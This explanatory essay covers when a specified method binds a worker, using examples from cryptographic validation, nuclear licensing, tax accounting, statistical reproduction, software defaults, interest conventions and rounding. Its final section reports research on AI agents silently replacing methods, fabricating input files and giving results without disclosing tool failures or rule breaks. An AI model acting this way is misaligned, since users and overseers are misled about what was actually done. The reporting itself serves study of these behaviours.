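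The delay can make a system less secure. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 4.2 that lets attackers steal keys, and the vendor repairs it in version 4.3 the next day. Until version 4.3 has a certificate, the agency can run either a certified module with a known flaw or a repaired one that counts as no protection. An official might accept the risk of either, but her approval wouldn't make version 4.3 validated.

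NIST has responded in several ways. Its manual includes a separate route for modules that vendors have changed to fix publicly known vulnerabilities. NIST is also automating some processing of laboratory reports. In June 2024 it introduced interim validation, initially for modules that had entered the queue before 2024.

With interim validation, an accredited laboratory still tests the module fully, but the government programme checks the report only for completeness. The certificate lasts two years instead of five, though the vendor can extend it to five by submitting a follow-up report, which the programme does review. An interim certificate meets the federal requirement as a full one does, but it is somewhat weaker evidence because fewer people have checked the laboratory's work.

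NIST says the interim option has greatly increased the rate at which it processes submissions. The queue gives this some support. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) named 13 modules that were still waiting on 30 November for a review to start. Nine had been waiting less than five weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had been waiting more than 11 months, and one of them almost 16. If eight-month waits were still normal, modules from more vendors should have been waiting for months. The list doesn't give the cause of the four long waits, which may not be NIST's fault, since a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee. These figures cover only one stage of the process.

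### Safety calculations at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation similarly ties approval to particular calculations. A nuclear plant's operator keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and uses calculations to show that it could withstand various accidents. The operator may change many things at the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. But under 10 CFR 50.59(c)(2)(viii), it needs a licence amendment before departing from a "method of evaluation" that the report describes and that supports the plant's design bases or safety analyses.

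One such method might be a computer program and a set of assumptions for predicting the highest pressure inside the reactor building after a steam pipe breaks. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, restates the two exceptions to the current requirement. An operator may change an element of a method, such as one of its assumptions, if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may also replace the whole method with one the NRC has approved for the intended application.

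"Conservative" here means the new result makes the plant look closer to its limit. In a made-up example, the building can withstand 60 psi, and the method in the report predicts a peak of 52 psi.

| Change | New prediction | Amendment needed for the change of method? |
|---|---|---|
| A different assumption about heat loss | 55 psi | No, because the result is conservative |
| A different assumption about heat loss | 52.1 psi | No, if the operator can show that this is essentially the same |
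| A different assumption about heat loss | 46 psi | Yes |
| A new program that the NRC hasn't approved | 55 psi | Yes, although the result is conservative |
| A new program that the NRC has approved for this calculation | 46 psi | No |

An engineer who remembers just that conservative results are allowed would get the fourth row wrong, because that exception covers only changes to part of a method. The NRC revised its guidance because some statements in the industry's guidelines could lead operators to misinterpret the definition.

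The lower figure of 46 psi requires an amendment even if it is more accurate, because the NRC may have relied on the original method's overestimate when it licensed the plant. Suppose that method overestimates the pressure by 6 psi. Without this requirement, the operator could adopt the accurate program and then run the reactor at higher power until the prediction rose to 52 psi. The report would show the same pressure as before, but the real pressure in an accident would be 6 psi higher. The NRC says it chose the wording in 1999 to keep control over the safety margins and conservative assumptions behind its licensing decisions.

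Changing the method can also hide the effect of a change to the plant. Suppose new equipment would raise the peak pressure by 4 psi. The old method gives 52 psi without the equipment and 56 with it, while the new program gives 46 and 50. An engineer who compares the old method's 52 with the new program's 50 would conclude that the equipment lowers the pressure by 2 psi. NRC staff warned against this kind of comparison in 1997 and required the operator to use one valid method for both calculations.

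The NRC now thinks the rule can discourage operators from using better tools. Many plants' reports describe old methods, and an operator may have to spend time and money on an amendment to use a more realistic one that would improve its safety analysis. Under the 2026 proposal, an operator could make some of these changes without an amendment if it had an approved programme for checking its models. The programme would have to test whether the software solves its equations correctly, how well its predictions match reality, and how uncertain they are.

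This would shift part of the NRC's attention from the model to the process for checking it. The NRC rejects a single generic programme because reactors and the physics vary too much, so it would have to approve a separate programme for each evaluation method. An operator with an approved programme for its pressure calculations, for example, couldn't use it to justify a new model of fuel temperature.

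The proposal was not yet law in autumn 2026. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October the agency described a different rule as its first major change to reactor regulations since the president ordered a review. Until a final rule takes effect, operators have to rely on the existing exceptions.

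### Consent to change an accounting method

Tax law can bind a taxpayer to a method the taxpayer chose. A new American business can usually choose among several permitted ways of calculating its income. Once it regularly uses one, section 446(e) of the Internal Revenue Code requires it to get the government's consent before calculating its taxable income by another. Treasury regulations require this consent even if the new method is proper.

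Suppose a design firm counts income when customers pay. It invoices customers for $30,000 in December 2026, and they pay in January 2027. At the start of 2027, the firm's bookkeeping agent switches to counting income when the firm earns it, because that gives a better picture of the business. The 2026 accounts leave out the $30,000 because nobody had paid yet, and the 2027 accounts leave it out because the firm earned it in 2026. Each year's return follows a recognised method, but the firm never pays tax on the money.

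Requiring consent gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a chance to prevent this. A firm that changes its method must normally make an adjustment that adds the missing $30,000 back to its taxable income. The adjustment can also help the taxpayer, since a switch in the other direction could result in the same income being taxed twice.

The IRS publishes a list of changes it automatically consents to if the taxpayer qualifies and files the right form. Unlike a silent change, the form shows the IRS what has changed and includes the adjustment. Correcting an arithmetic mistake doesn't require consent. If the agent had typed $3,000 instead of $30,000, the firm could correct the figure without changing its method.

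The firm needs consent for its own change, even though thousands of others already count income when they earn it. Approvals of cryptography and nuclear calculations are similarly specific. Many programs implement AES, but a federal certificate covers only a particular module, version and configuration. A nuclear operator has to know which calculation the NRC has approved a program for.

A worker asked to "use an approved method" needs to know what the approval covers. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to use "the NRC-approved program" to calculate the pressure after a steam-pipe break. Before starting work, the agent should read the approval letter to find out which accident it covers, which version of the program the NRC reviewed, and what conditions the NRC set. A letter that covers only a break in a water pipe doesn't approve the program for this calculation, even if the program has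 the right name.

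## Reproducing a published analysis or matching an existing system

The design firm needs consent to change how it counts income because one year's accounts have to fit the next. Two other common jobs, rerunning a published analysis and replacing part of a working system, make a method binding for a similar reason, usually with no official involved. In both, someone will compare the new output with something that already exists, and a different method can spoil the comparison even if its answer is better.

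### Reproducing, replicating and checking robustness

Suppose a clinic's report states that patients wait 26 minutes on average, based on five patients who waited 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 minutes.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. To reproduce the clinic's figure, a worker would calculate the mean of the same five waits. Replicating a result means trying to answer the same question with new data, so the worker would time other patients. A robustness check applies a different method to the same data. For example, the worker might take the median, the middle value of the five, which a single very long wait affects much less than the mean.

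| Test | Data | Method | What a different answer could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same five waits | Mean | The report contains a mistake or leaves out a step. |
| Replication | Other patients' waits | Mean | The report is wrong, the clinic has changed, or these patients differ by chance. |
| Robustness check | The same five waits | Median | The answer depends on the method, or the report is wrong. |

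The requirement to follow the method is strictest in a reproduction. According to the academies' report, many reproductions should match the original almost bit for bit, whereas a replication can be more or less successful.

Whether the requester writes "reproduce" or "replicate" is a weak cue to what they want, because scientific fields use the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Someone who sends a paper's own data and code with the request "Please replicate this paper" is probably asking to have it reproduced.

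### Why a better method defeats a reproduction

The mean of the five waits is 20 minutes, not 26. The report may have used 90 instead of 60 for the longest wait, which would give (5 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 90) / 5 = 26. A worker who repeats the calculation finds at once that something is wrong.

Suppose an AI assistant gets the same job, decides that the median is a better measure, and reports 10 minutes. That fairly describes a typical wait, but the median is 10 whether the longest wait was 60 minutes or 90, so the clinic can't use it to find the typing mistake. Nor can the clinic tell from the two figures, 26 and 10, that 6 minutes of the gap come from the mistake and 10 from the change of method.

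The same thing happens in larger studies, where it is harder to see. In one attempt to reproduce the Alzheimer's studies, an agent left out the adjustments for patients' demographics. If its answer had differed from the published one, the difference would have been weak evidence of an error in the original.

The worker has to copy the original's faults as well. Suppose the published code counts one patient twice. If he removes the duplicate before running anything and gets a different answer from the paper, he can't tell whether the duplicate explains the whole difference. If he leaves it in and gets the published figure, he has good reason to think he has the right data and settings. A second run without the duplicate then shows how much it changed the result.

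A successful reproduction proves fairly little about whether a conclusion is sound. If the report had given the correct mean of 20 minutes, the worker would have reproduced it exactly, but four of the five patients waited 15 minutes or less, so the median would be more useful to someone deciding how long to take off work. A requester who wants to check the conclusion as well as the arithmetic needs a robustness check too, which the worker can suggest.

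### Software defaults that change the method

A worker can change the method without meaning to, because a named method often leaves settings unspecified and the software fills them in. CAMIS, a project that compares statistical programs, mainly R and SAS, has found several cases in which the two give different results for the same analysis and each is correct by its own documentation.

The first quartile is one of these cases. It is roughly the value with a quarter of the data below it, but no value can have exactly a quarter of ten numbers below it. R Project's *Sample Quantiles* lists nine ways to handle this. The table applies four of them to the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

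| Definition | How it works | First quartile |
|---|---|---|
| R's default | Go a quarter of the way from the first value to the last (1 + 0.25 × 9) | 3.25 |
| SAS's default | Take the first value that has at least a quarter of the data at or below it | 3 |
| Minitab and SPSS | Go to position 0.25 × 11 | 2.75 |
| The definition that Hyndman and Fan recommended in 1996 | Go to position 0.25 × 10⅓ + ⅓ | 2.92 |

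(If exactly a quarter of the data lie at or below a value, SAS averages that value and the next, according to SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*.)

The difference can be much larger if neighboring values in the data are far apart. CAMIS's *Deriving Quantiles or Percentiles in R vs SAS* uses ten values that jump from 40 to 150 in the middle. The 40th percentile is 106 in R and 95 in SAS. A worker can make R match SAS by changing one setting, but that SAS procedure has no setting that matches R's default, so he would have to program the calculation.

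R kept its default quantile definition to match an existing system. When Hyndman offered R's developers a new function with all nine definitions, he preferred the one he and Fan had recommended. But in *Suggestion for quantile.default()*, he was happy to keep the old default if backward compatibility mattered, and the developers kept it. He noted that the difference is negligible in moderate to large samples.

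Survival analysis has more of these traps. A Cox model compares how quickly patients in two groups die, using the order of the deaths. Suppose two of five patients with the same risk die on the same day, so the deaths are tied and their order is unknown. Breslow's method treats both deaths as coming from five patients, while Efron's treats the second as coming from four. According to CAMIS's *R vs SAS*, SAS uses Breslow's method by default and R uses Efron's. Breslow's was the easiest to program, so it came first and stayed the default in most software. Efron's is more accurate if there are many ties.

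*Key Considerations When Understanding Differences in Statistical Methodology Implementations Across Programming Languages* (Jen, Varney and colleagues, 2023) compares R and SAS, run with their default settings, on data from 500 heart-attack patients. The ratio of the two groups' death rates was 0.583 in R and 0.584 in SAS, a negligible difference. The 95% interval for median survival in the smaller group, of 78 patients, differed more. It ran from 1.27 to 4.24 years in R but from 1.15 to 3.77 in SAS, because the programs calculate it on different scales by default. The results were identical when both programs used the same settings.

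Sometimes only one program gives a number. In one of CAMIS's examples, five of ten patients have died by day 87, and the other five are still alive when they leave the study, the last of them on day 118. R gives a median survival of 102.5 days, halfway between 87 and 118, but SAS reports that it can't evaluate the median. An agent that converts an old SAS program to R could therefore fill in a cell that is empty in the published table.

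Drug companies' usual check might not catch any of this. A second programmer produces the results independently, and the company compares the two sets. Jen and colleagues point out that, until recently, both programmers nearly always used the same language. If the plan asked only for "the first quartile", two programmers using SAS would get the same answer without either having chosen how to calculate it.

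Upgrading a program can also change its defaults. In 2019 the R Project replaced the random sampling method in R's `sample()` function because the old one made some members of a large population noticeably more likely to be drawn than others. From version 3.6.0, the same seed therefore gives different draws. Suppose a paper from 2018 used seed 2071 to choose 500 households from a register. A worker who runs its code in a current version of R will usually get different households, with no sign in the output that the method has changed. The new method is better, but to reproduce the paper he needs the old one, which R still provides as an option.

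A request to reproduce a result therefore covers the software's version and settings as well as the method's name. FDA doesn't require any specific software for statistical analyses, so a company can usually choose. But Jen and colleagues warn that if a reviewer tries to reproduce the company's results in another programming language, the company has to be able to explain any differences, or the reviewer may doubt the whole submission.

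### Interest that a contract fixes

Using a different calculation method from the one in a contract can mean paying the wrong amount. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Day count conventions* explains that a day count convention determines how the parties calculate the interest for a period. The convention is usually a fraction whose numerator is the number of days in the period, counting either actual days or 30 days for every month, and whose denominator is often 360 or 365.

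Suppose a company borrows $10,000,000 at 5% from 1 January to 1 March in a year that isn't a leap year.

| Convention | Share of a year | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 30/360 | 60 / 360 | $83,333 |
| Actual/360 | 59 / 360 | $81,944 |
| Actual/365 | 59 / 365 | $80,822 |

If the contract specifies 30/360, an agent that "corrects" the calculation to actual/365 makes the company underpay by $2,511, even though actual/365 is closest to what most people would understand by 5% a year. A test may miss a wrong convention if the programmer picks dates for which two conventions give the same result. In a leap year, for example, the same period has 60 days, so 30/360 and actual/360 both give $83,333.

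A borrower in Ohio sued over a similar difference. Its loan had an initial rate of 8.93% "per annum", but the bank charged a 360th of that rate for each of the year's 365 days, which comes to 9.05% over a year (8.93 × 365 / 360). The bank pointed to a clause that provided for interest "on a 365/360 basis" and described the calculation. In *JNT Properties, L.L.C. v. KeyBank Natl. Assn*, Pfeifer (2012), writing for the Ohio Supreme Court, accepted that the borrower was paying more than it would with annual interest. He found the clause badly written but clear about the method, so the bank won. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already rejected a similar claim in *Kreisler & Kreisler, LLC v. National City Bank, et al* (2011).

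Even the name of a convention may not identify a single method. ISDA's *EMU and Market Conventions*, a memo from the derivatives trade association, describes at least three meanings of "actual/actual". For interest on £10,000 at 10% from 1 November 2003 to 1 May 2004, one treats the period as half a year and gives £500. Another divides the days in 2003 by 365 and the days in 2004 by 366, which gives £497.72. A third divides all 182 days by 366, because the period includes 29 February, and gives £497.27. ISDA strongly advised its members to specify which they meant.

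The memo dates from just before the euro replaced 11 national currencies, when trade associations wanted to standardise these conventions. They thought the conventions differed mainly for historical reasons, but recommended leaving existing contracts unchanged. Changing a contract's terms normally requires the consent of everyone involved, which is hard to get from all the holders of a bond. The change could also create a mismatch with another contract. For example, an investor might have a £10 million bond paying 10% and have agreed to pass its interest to a bank under a swap. If the bond changed to the second version of actual/actual and the swap stayed on the first, the investor would receive £497,724 for that half-year but owe £500,000.

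Governments planned to change the conventions on their own bonds anyway, and some contracts had to change because the interest rates they referred to were about to disappear. One Belgian rate assumed a 365-day year, while its European replacement assumed 360 days. For the old contracts, ISDA multiplied the new rate by 365/360, so that 10% became 10.139%, which kept the payments close to what the parties had agreed.

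### Rounding that another system expects

Many people learn at school to round halves up. Another rule is to round them to the nearest even number.

| Number | Half up | Half to even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total (exact: 8)** | **10** | **8** |

Rounding halves up makes a total of positive numbers slightly too high. Rounding halves to even avoids this because about half of them are rounded down. CRAN's *Rounding to Decimal Digits in Binary* explains that this is why rounding to even is the default in the main international standard for computer arithmetic.

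Suppose a shop promises its customers a loyalty point for every pound they spend, with halves rounded up on each purchase. A customer who spends £0.50, £1.50, £2.50 and £3.50 has earned 10 points. CAMIS's *R v SAS rounding* explains that the `round()` function rounds 12.5 to 13 in SAS but to 12 in R. A programmer who moves the scheme from SAS to R and still uses `round()` would award the customer 8 points. The customer should get 10 because the shop promised to round halves up, even though 8 is arguably the more accurate total.

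Refunds would cause another problem. SAS rounds halves away from zero, so a refund of £2.50 deducts 3 points. If an R programmer fixes the rounding of purchases by writing his own "half up" rule, the same refund may deduct only 2, because the rule rounds −2.5 up to −2. He would have to test negative amounts to notice the difference.

### When any method will do

The rules for the programming language C take the opposite approach. Suppose a C program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and prints the total. A compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the computer, may leave out all the additions and print 5050.

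The C standard defines what a program does by describing an imaginary machine that carries out every step, but a real computer has to match that machine only in its "observable behaviour". This mainly means what the program writes to files, its exchanges with the user, and its use of memory that the programmer has marked as special. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule, because the computer only has to behave as if it had followed the steps. The compiler can treat the written steps as incidental because the standard specifies what must stay the same.

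If a worker is reproducing an analysis and the published code takes six hours because of a clumsy loop, he may replace the loop with a faster one that gives the same output for every possible input. This is different from using another method that happens to give the same answer on the dataset in the analysis.

Small changes can fail that test. In the arithmetic most computers use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A compiler that follows the usual rules can't reorder those additions, though many compilers have a setting that allows it. *SAS comparisons*, a guide to R's survival software, gives the order of arithmetic as one reason R and SAS can disagree in the final digits without either being wrong.

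The as-if rule also has a weakness, which is that people may depend on something that isn't on the list of observable behaviour. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory with zeros once it no longer needs it. Since nothing in the program reads the zeros, the compiler may delete that step to save time. The program's output is the same, but an attacker who gets access to the memory could find the password. (The 2023 version of the standard added a function for erasing data that is meant to prevent this.)

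Most systems have no such list. A company's customer database might always export names in alphabetical order, though nobody promised that it would, and a colleague might later write a script that relies on the order to find duplicates. A programmer who then replaces the database with a faster one that exports the same names in a different order will break the script without knowing it exists. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, which holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors.

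The change to R's sampler had a side effect of this kind. One user's normally distributed random numbers changed, although the new version had altered only how `sample()` works. In *Change in normal random numbers between R 3.5.3 and R 3.6.0*, Martin explained that this happens only if the program calls `sample()` or a similar function first. Both kinds of draw take their numbers from the same stream, so if `sample()` uses more or fewer of them, every later draw changes.

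Before replacing part of a system, the worker should find out which people and programs use its output and what they rely on in it. Comparing new output with stored output helps, but it finds only the differences it tests for. A check that sorts two lists of names before comparing them would not detect a change in their order.

### Matching first and improving afterwards

If a worker has to match an old result and thinks he can improve on it, he should match it first, then try the improvement, and report the two separately. For the clinic, he might write, "The report's figure of 26 minutes doesn't follow from its data, which give a mean of 20. As a separate check, the median wait is 10." The clinic can then correct the mistake immediately and decide later whether to publish medians in future.

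He needs to decide how close counts as a match before he starts, for the same reason that trial teams fix their analysis plans early. Requiring identical digits may be too strict. CAMIS's *Estimating and Testing Cause Specific Hazard Ratio Using R* found that R and SAS agreed only to the fourth decimal place in one analysis, even with matching settings. But a 1% tolerance would be too loose for the heart-attack data, because results from Breslow's method would count as matching Efron's.

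If the results don't match, the software's version and defaults are a good place to look first because they are easy to check. The analyst should change one setting at a time and be careful about stopping at the first one that works. For the numbers from 1 to 10, three of R's nine quantile definitions give a first quartile of 3, so a published 3 doesn't show which one the researchers used. A published median of 5.5 would rule out one of the three, and other figures in the paper might separate the remaining two.

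Sometimes the analyst can't match the published result. The code may be missing, or the researchers may have made choices about the data that they never wrote down. He should then report that he couldn't reproduce the result and list what he tried. Failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the paper is wrong. He also shouldn't present a result from his own method as a reproduction, even if it supports the paper's conclusion.

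Once he has a match, he can make improvements one at a time, so he knows what caused each change in the answer. In the discussion of R's sampler, Murdoch gave package developers similar advice. They should switch back to the old sampler only in tests that compare new output with saved results, never in the functions that people use. After a year or so, they should remove the old setting and save new results. This gives users the better sampler immediately, and developers can still use the tests to check whether anything else has broken.

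Changing a shared system requires agreement, even when the change is an improvement. A programmer whose invoices have to match a customer's rounding can propose a better rule, but both companies have to switch on the same day. Until then, he could print the more accurate total in an internal report, with a label explaining why it differs from the invoice.

Matching an old figure is wasted work if nobody will compare the new one with it. A clinic manager who has never relied on the old report and wants to know how long patients wait this month can ask for the median and ignore the old report's figure of 26.

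## What AI agents do when the specified method is hard to run

An AI agent that can't get a paper's code to run faces much the same choice as the assistant whose mixed model failed to converge. It can keep trying, report that it failed, or switch to something easier without saying so. Anthropic and OpenAI have published what they want their models to do in such cases, and researchers have begun to test what agents actually do.

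### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training. It says Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. In the blood-pressure example, an assistant would be reading the analyst too literally if it returned only the software's error message, and too liberally if it treated the model she named as a mere hint. Claude may object to a user's chosen approach but should respect the user's decision. If it does less than the user asked, it shouldn't pass off the weaker work as what the user wanted.

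OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, which means considering the user's likely purpose as well as her words. A model that can't carry out an instruction should say so, then follow the remaining instructions, or decline if it can't proceed.

The appeal to the spirit of an instruction could lead a model to infer that the analyst only wants a good estimate, and to switch to compound symmetry in good faith. The Spec limits this by requiring the model to stay within its "scope of autonomy", the agreed bounds on what it may do by itself, even if a step outside seems to be in the user's best interest. If the model can't finish the task within those bounds, it should tell the analyst and ask for approval. In Raz's terms, the rule gives the model an exclusionary reason. But it protects a method only if the method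 is part of the agreed scope, and an analyst who types one sentence may not have made that clear.

The scope rule is less helpful when someone outside the conversation requires the method. It lets the original user or developer approve a change, so an analyst's "use whatever works" would count as approval even if only the trial's sponsor can change the plan. A protocol in the project folder has no authority of its own under the Spec, although a model should consider it as evidence of the user's purpose and the interests of third parties. OpenAI's highest-ranking rules are partly meant to keep models from breaking the law, which might protect some methods that a regulation requires, but they help less when a contract or the purpose of a study requires the method. Anthropic's principle of respecting the user's decision has a similar gap, since the decision may not be the user's to make.

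These provisions come from the Spec's October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The latest, from 18 August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its released models didn't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how closely the models follow it.

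### Thirty attempts to reproduce machine-learning research

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. They checked whether each program ran and whether the experiment tested the original paper's claim. They found no problems in 13 attempts and 33 problems across the other 17.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
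|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent ran only 4 of 12 planned conditions for an image generator. |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | It trained a summarising model from scratch after failing to download the trained one. |
| Core method missing or replaced | 5 | It tested a language model on tasks of its own choosing. |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A cut-down image-analysis network beat the full one. |
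| Results under the wrong name | 2 | It labelled a score "acc" where the checking program expected "accuracy". |

The paper's most striking example is a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, then having a language model, the generator, write an answer from the results. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a rule that looked up exactly matching strings. The scores matched without any training. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the system worked, even though the generator was missing.

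The paper's appendix gives a different account of the same run, in which the search failed and the generator answered from memory. It got 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. In this account the agent didn't replace the generator, and anyone who looked at the low score would have had reason to suspect a problem. The string lookup illustrates silent substitution well, but it may not have happened.

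PEGASUS, the summarising model in the table, is a clearer case. Much of its performance comes from earlier training on a large body of text, but the agent skipped that step and trained a new copy on 50,000 examples. This copy did 32% worse than one rival and 55% worse than another, although the original paper ranked PEGASUS first. A reader of these results might conclude that the paper was wrong, even though the agent hadn't tested its claim.

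In another case, the agent had to test a method for controlling simulated robots. All nine robot runs crashed, but the agent still claimed success at this kind of control in its report, based on a much simpler task in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

The total of 17 flawed runs overstates how often agents replaced a method. It includes flaws such as running out of time after 4 of 12 conditions of the right experiment, or labelling the right score "acc". Even among the five cases of a missing or replaced method, the agent never ran the comparison in two, and training was unstable in one.

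Judging by the run descriptions, about six of the 30 runs involved a method substitution. They are the question-answering system, PEGASUS, the robot controller, the language model tested on the wrong tasks, an image classifier that the agent also trained from scratch, and a search engine whose training left out the hardest examples. The paper defines such changes as silent, but except for the robot controller, the descriptions include little about what the agent told its user.

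### What the written constraints achieved

Yu and colleagues wrote down in advance the constraints each reproduction had to preserve: the parts the code must contain, the data and training procedure, the scores to report, and which method should perform best.

These constraints also limit what an agent may change when it runs into difficulty. If a program runs out of memory while processing images of 256 × 256 pixels, the agent must keep the images at that size, but it may process fewer at a time and combine the results before each update. This is slower than shrinking the images to 64 × 64, but it keeps the experiment much closer to the original, because shrinking them would remove most of the detail.

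One published set of constraints for a document-search method allows smaller batches and shorter training so that the work fits on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. In that case, a smaller experiment is a fallback approved in advance.

After a run, the system makes three checks. The first compares the scores with the published ones and checks that the method still beats its rivals. The second uses a language model to read the agent's report and judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. The third searches the code for the required parts. A string lookup that produced the right scores should pass the first check but fail the third, because the code would lack the generator.

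To see how much each check mattered, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The full system averaged 44.2 out of 100.

| Check removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Comparison of scores | −0.7 |
| Review of the evidence and reasoning | −5.5 |
| Search for required code | −1.6 |

The researchers conclude that comparing scores is a poor safeguard and that reviewing the reasoning is the most valuable check. That is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. According to the appendix, they removed each check by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts, so the drop in score may partly show how much those instructions helped the agent do the work. The score also rewards tidy code, reliability and completeness, and it doesn't measure how many substitutions each check caught.

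The 30 runs appear to come from Yu and colleagues' own system, which calls Claude at each step. If so, 17 runs went wrong even though the agent had the constraints in writing. The paper doesn't give a comparable count for agents without written constraints, so there is no way to tell from it how many substitutions the constraints prevented.

Yu and colleagues compared their system with four others that had equivalent instructions. Theirs scored 58.8, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 51.0. They report that Claude Code often dealt with slow or mismatched code by skipping parts of a network or lowering the image resolution. But they designed the winning system, the tasks and the scoring. Also, software assigned the failure categories by searching the checks' output for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted". Other researchers would need to repeat the work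 before the percentages could be used to estimate how agents generally behave.

### Unreadable files and missing tools

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at disclosure in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that prevented the agent from doing what the user asked, and checked whether the final reply mentioned the obstacle.

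| Obstacle | What the agent did without telling the user | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The requested file won't open, but a similar one will | Used the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no tool for downloading the requested file | Left out the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
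| The requested file doesn't exist | Left out the failed download | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The last average comes from the individual models' figures. The paper prints 60.7%.)

The third row is the closest to method substitution. In some of these tasks, the user named a document marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL", but the agent took numbers from another file in the same folder and presented them as coming from the official one. A user who needed the official figures for an audit would have had no reason to doubt the agent's numbers.

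When agents couldn't obtain a file, they sometimes wrote one, saved it under the requested name and analysed it. In tasks where they had no download tool, they passed off an invented file as real 22% of the time on average. GPT-5 also wrote such files, but it consistently labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

Guo and colleagues call an agent deceptive if its report makes its actions look more successful than they were. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. But in some runs, the agent's own log recorded the failure. One log contained the line "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave the user a specific dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner.

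The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models. Many of the original tasks had required a fixed form of answer, such as one choice from a list, which left no way to report that a file couldn't be opened. Without this requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5.

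In another test, the same models received instructions not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual. The share of their failures that they hid fell from 63.8% to 25%, from 83.3% to 50% and from 77.5% to 30%.

These rates don't show how often agents substitute methods in ordinary work, because the researchers blocked the proper route in every task. GPT-5 also judged all the replies, including its own. The models are no longer new, and OpenAI has released several since GPT-5.

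### The currency converter that did its own sums

A November 2025 tutorial from Google and the data-science site Kaggle contains an accidental test of a binding method requirement. It shows how to build an agent that converts currency. The agent looks up the fee and the exchange rate, then must pass the arithmetic to a calculation tool, because its instructions forbid it to do any itself.

The tool sometimes returned program code, or a message that it had finished, instead of a number. A researcher reran the agent with Gemini 3 Pro and looked at 20 runs in which this happened. In 16 of them, the agent gave the user a final amount that no tool had produced. In one run, it took a 1% fee from $1,250, converted the remaining $1,237.50, and correctly reported 103,430.25 rupees. Gemini 3 never warned the user that anything had gone wrong in the runs where it broke the rule. Other models, including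 some of OpenAI's, supplied their own final amount in 65% to 100% of such runs. Gemini 3's arithmetic was typically right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the original tutorial, often got the final amount wrong.

The instructions were less clear about what to do when the tool failed. The agent was supposed to stop if a tool returned the status "error", but the calculation tool's reply had no status. The agent was also supposed to have the tool write code for the calculation, so a reply containing only code arguably fit the instructions.

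Someone else repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke the rule every time with the original instructions and never with clearer ones. The clearer instructions asked the tool to calculate the amount rather than write code, told the agent to stop if any tool seemed not to be working, and gave stopping priority over finishing the conversion. Because these changes were made together, the test doesn't show which one mattered. Whoever wrote them also knew exactly what had gone wrong, which someone writing instructions for a new agent wouldn't.

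The second person thought this meant the model was probably confused, but the first replied that the ban was perfectly clear and that the model had shown no doubt about it until the tool failed. Some summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning support him, because in them the model recognised that doing the sum itself would break the rule and considered crediting the result to the tool. However, he chose the extracts himself and didn't count how often such reasoning occurred, so they show that the model can reason this way, but not that it usually does.

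### Choices that nobody specified

Agents can also choose methods badly when nothing has failed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, the systems chose from a list of 20 benchmark datasets for the same task. Agent Laboratory favoured those at the top of the list and selected the first four at rates of 82.4% with one prompt and 79.6% with another.

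Nobody had told the system which benchmarks to use, so this isn't a method substitution, but it does show a risk in leaving the choice open. A researcher who reads that a new method did well on four benchmarks may assume someone had a scientific reason for choosing them, when the system may have picked them because of where they appeared in a list.

### Why agents replace methods

Limited computing power can explain why an agent gives up on a method, but not why it leaves the change out of its report. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the incomplete runs to hardware limits. Adding "I trained this from scratch because the download failed" to a report takes no extra memory. Most of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested didn't mention that their tools were broken, even though their tasks were simple.

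Training could explain why agents substitute another method and don't disclose it. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers train models to favor answers that look helpful and complete over answers that admit a gap. They add that a tool failure usually reaches the agent as one line of text, with no penalty for ignoring it. The effect of fixed answer formats is consistent with this explanation, but the agent could also just be following its most explicit instruction.

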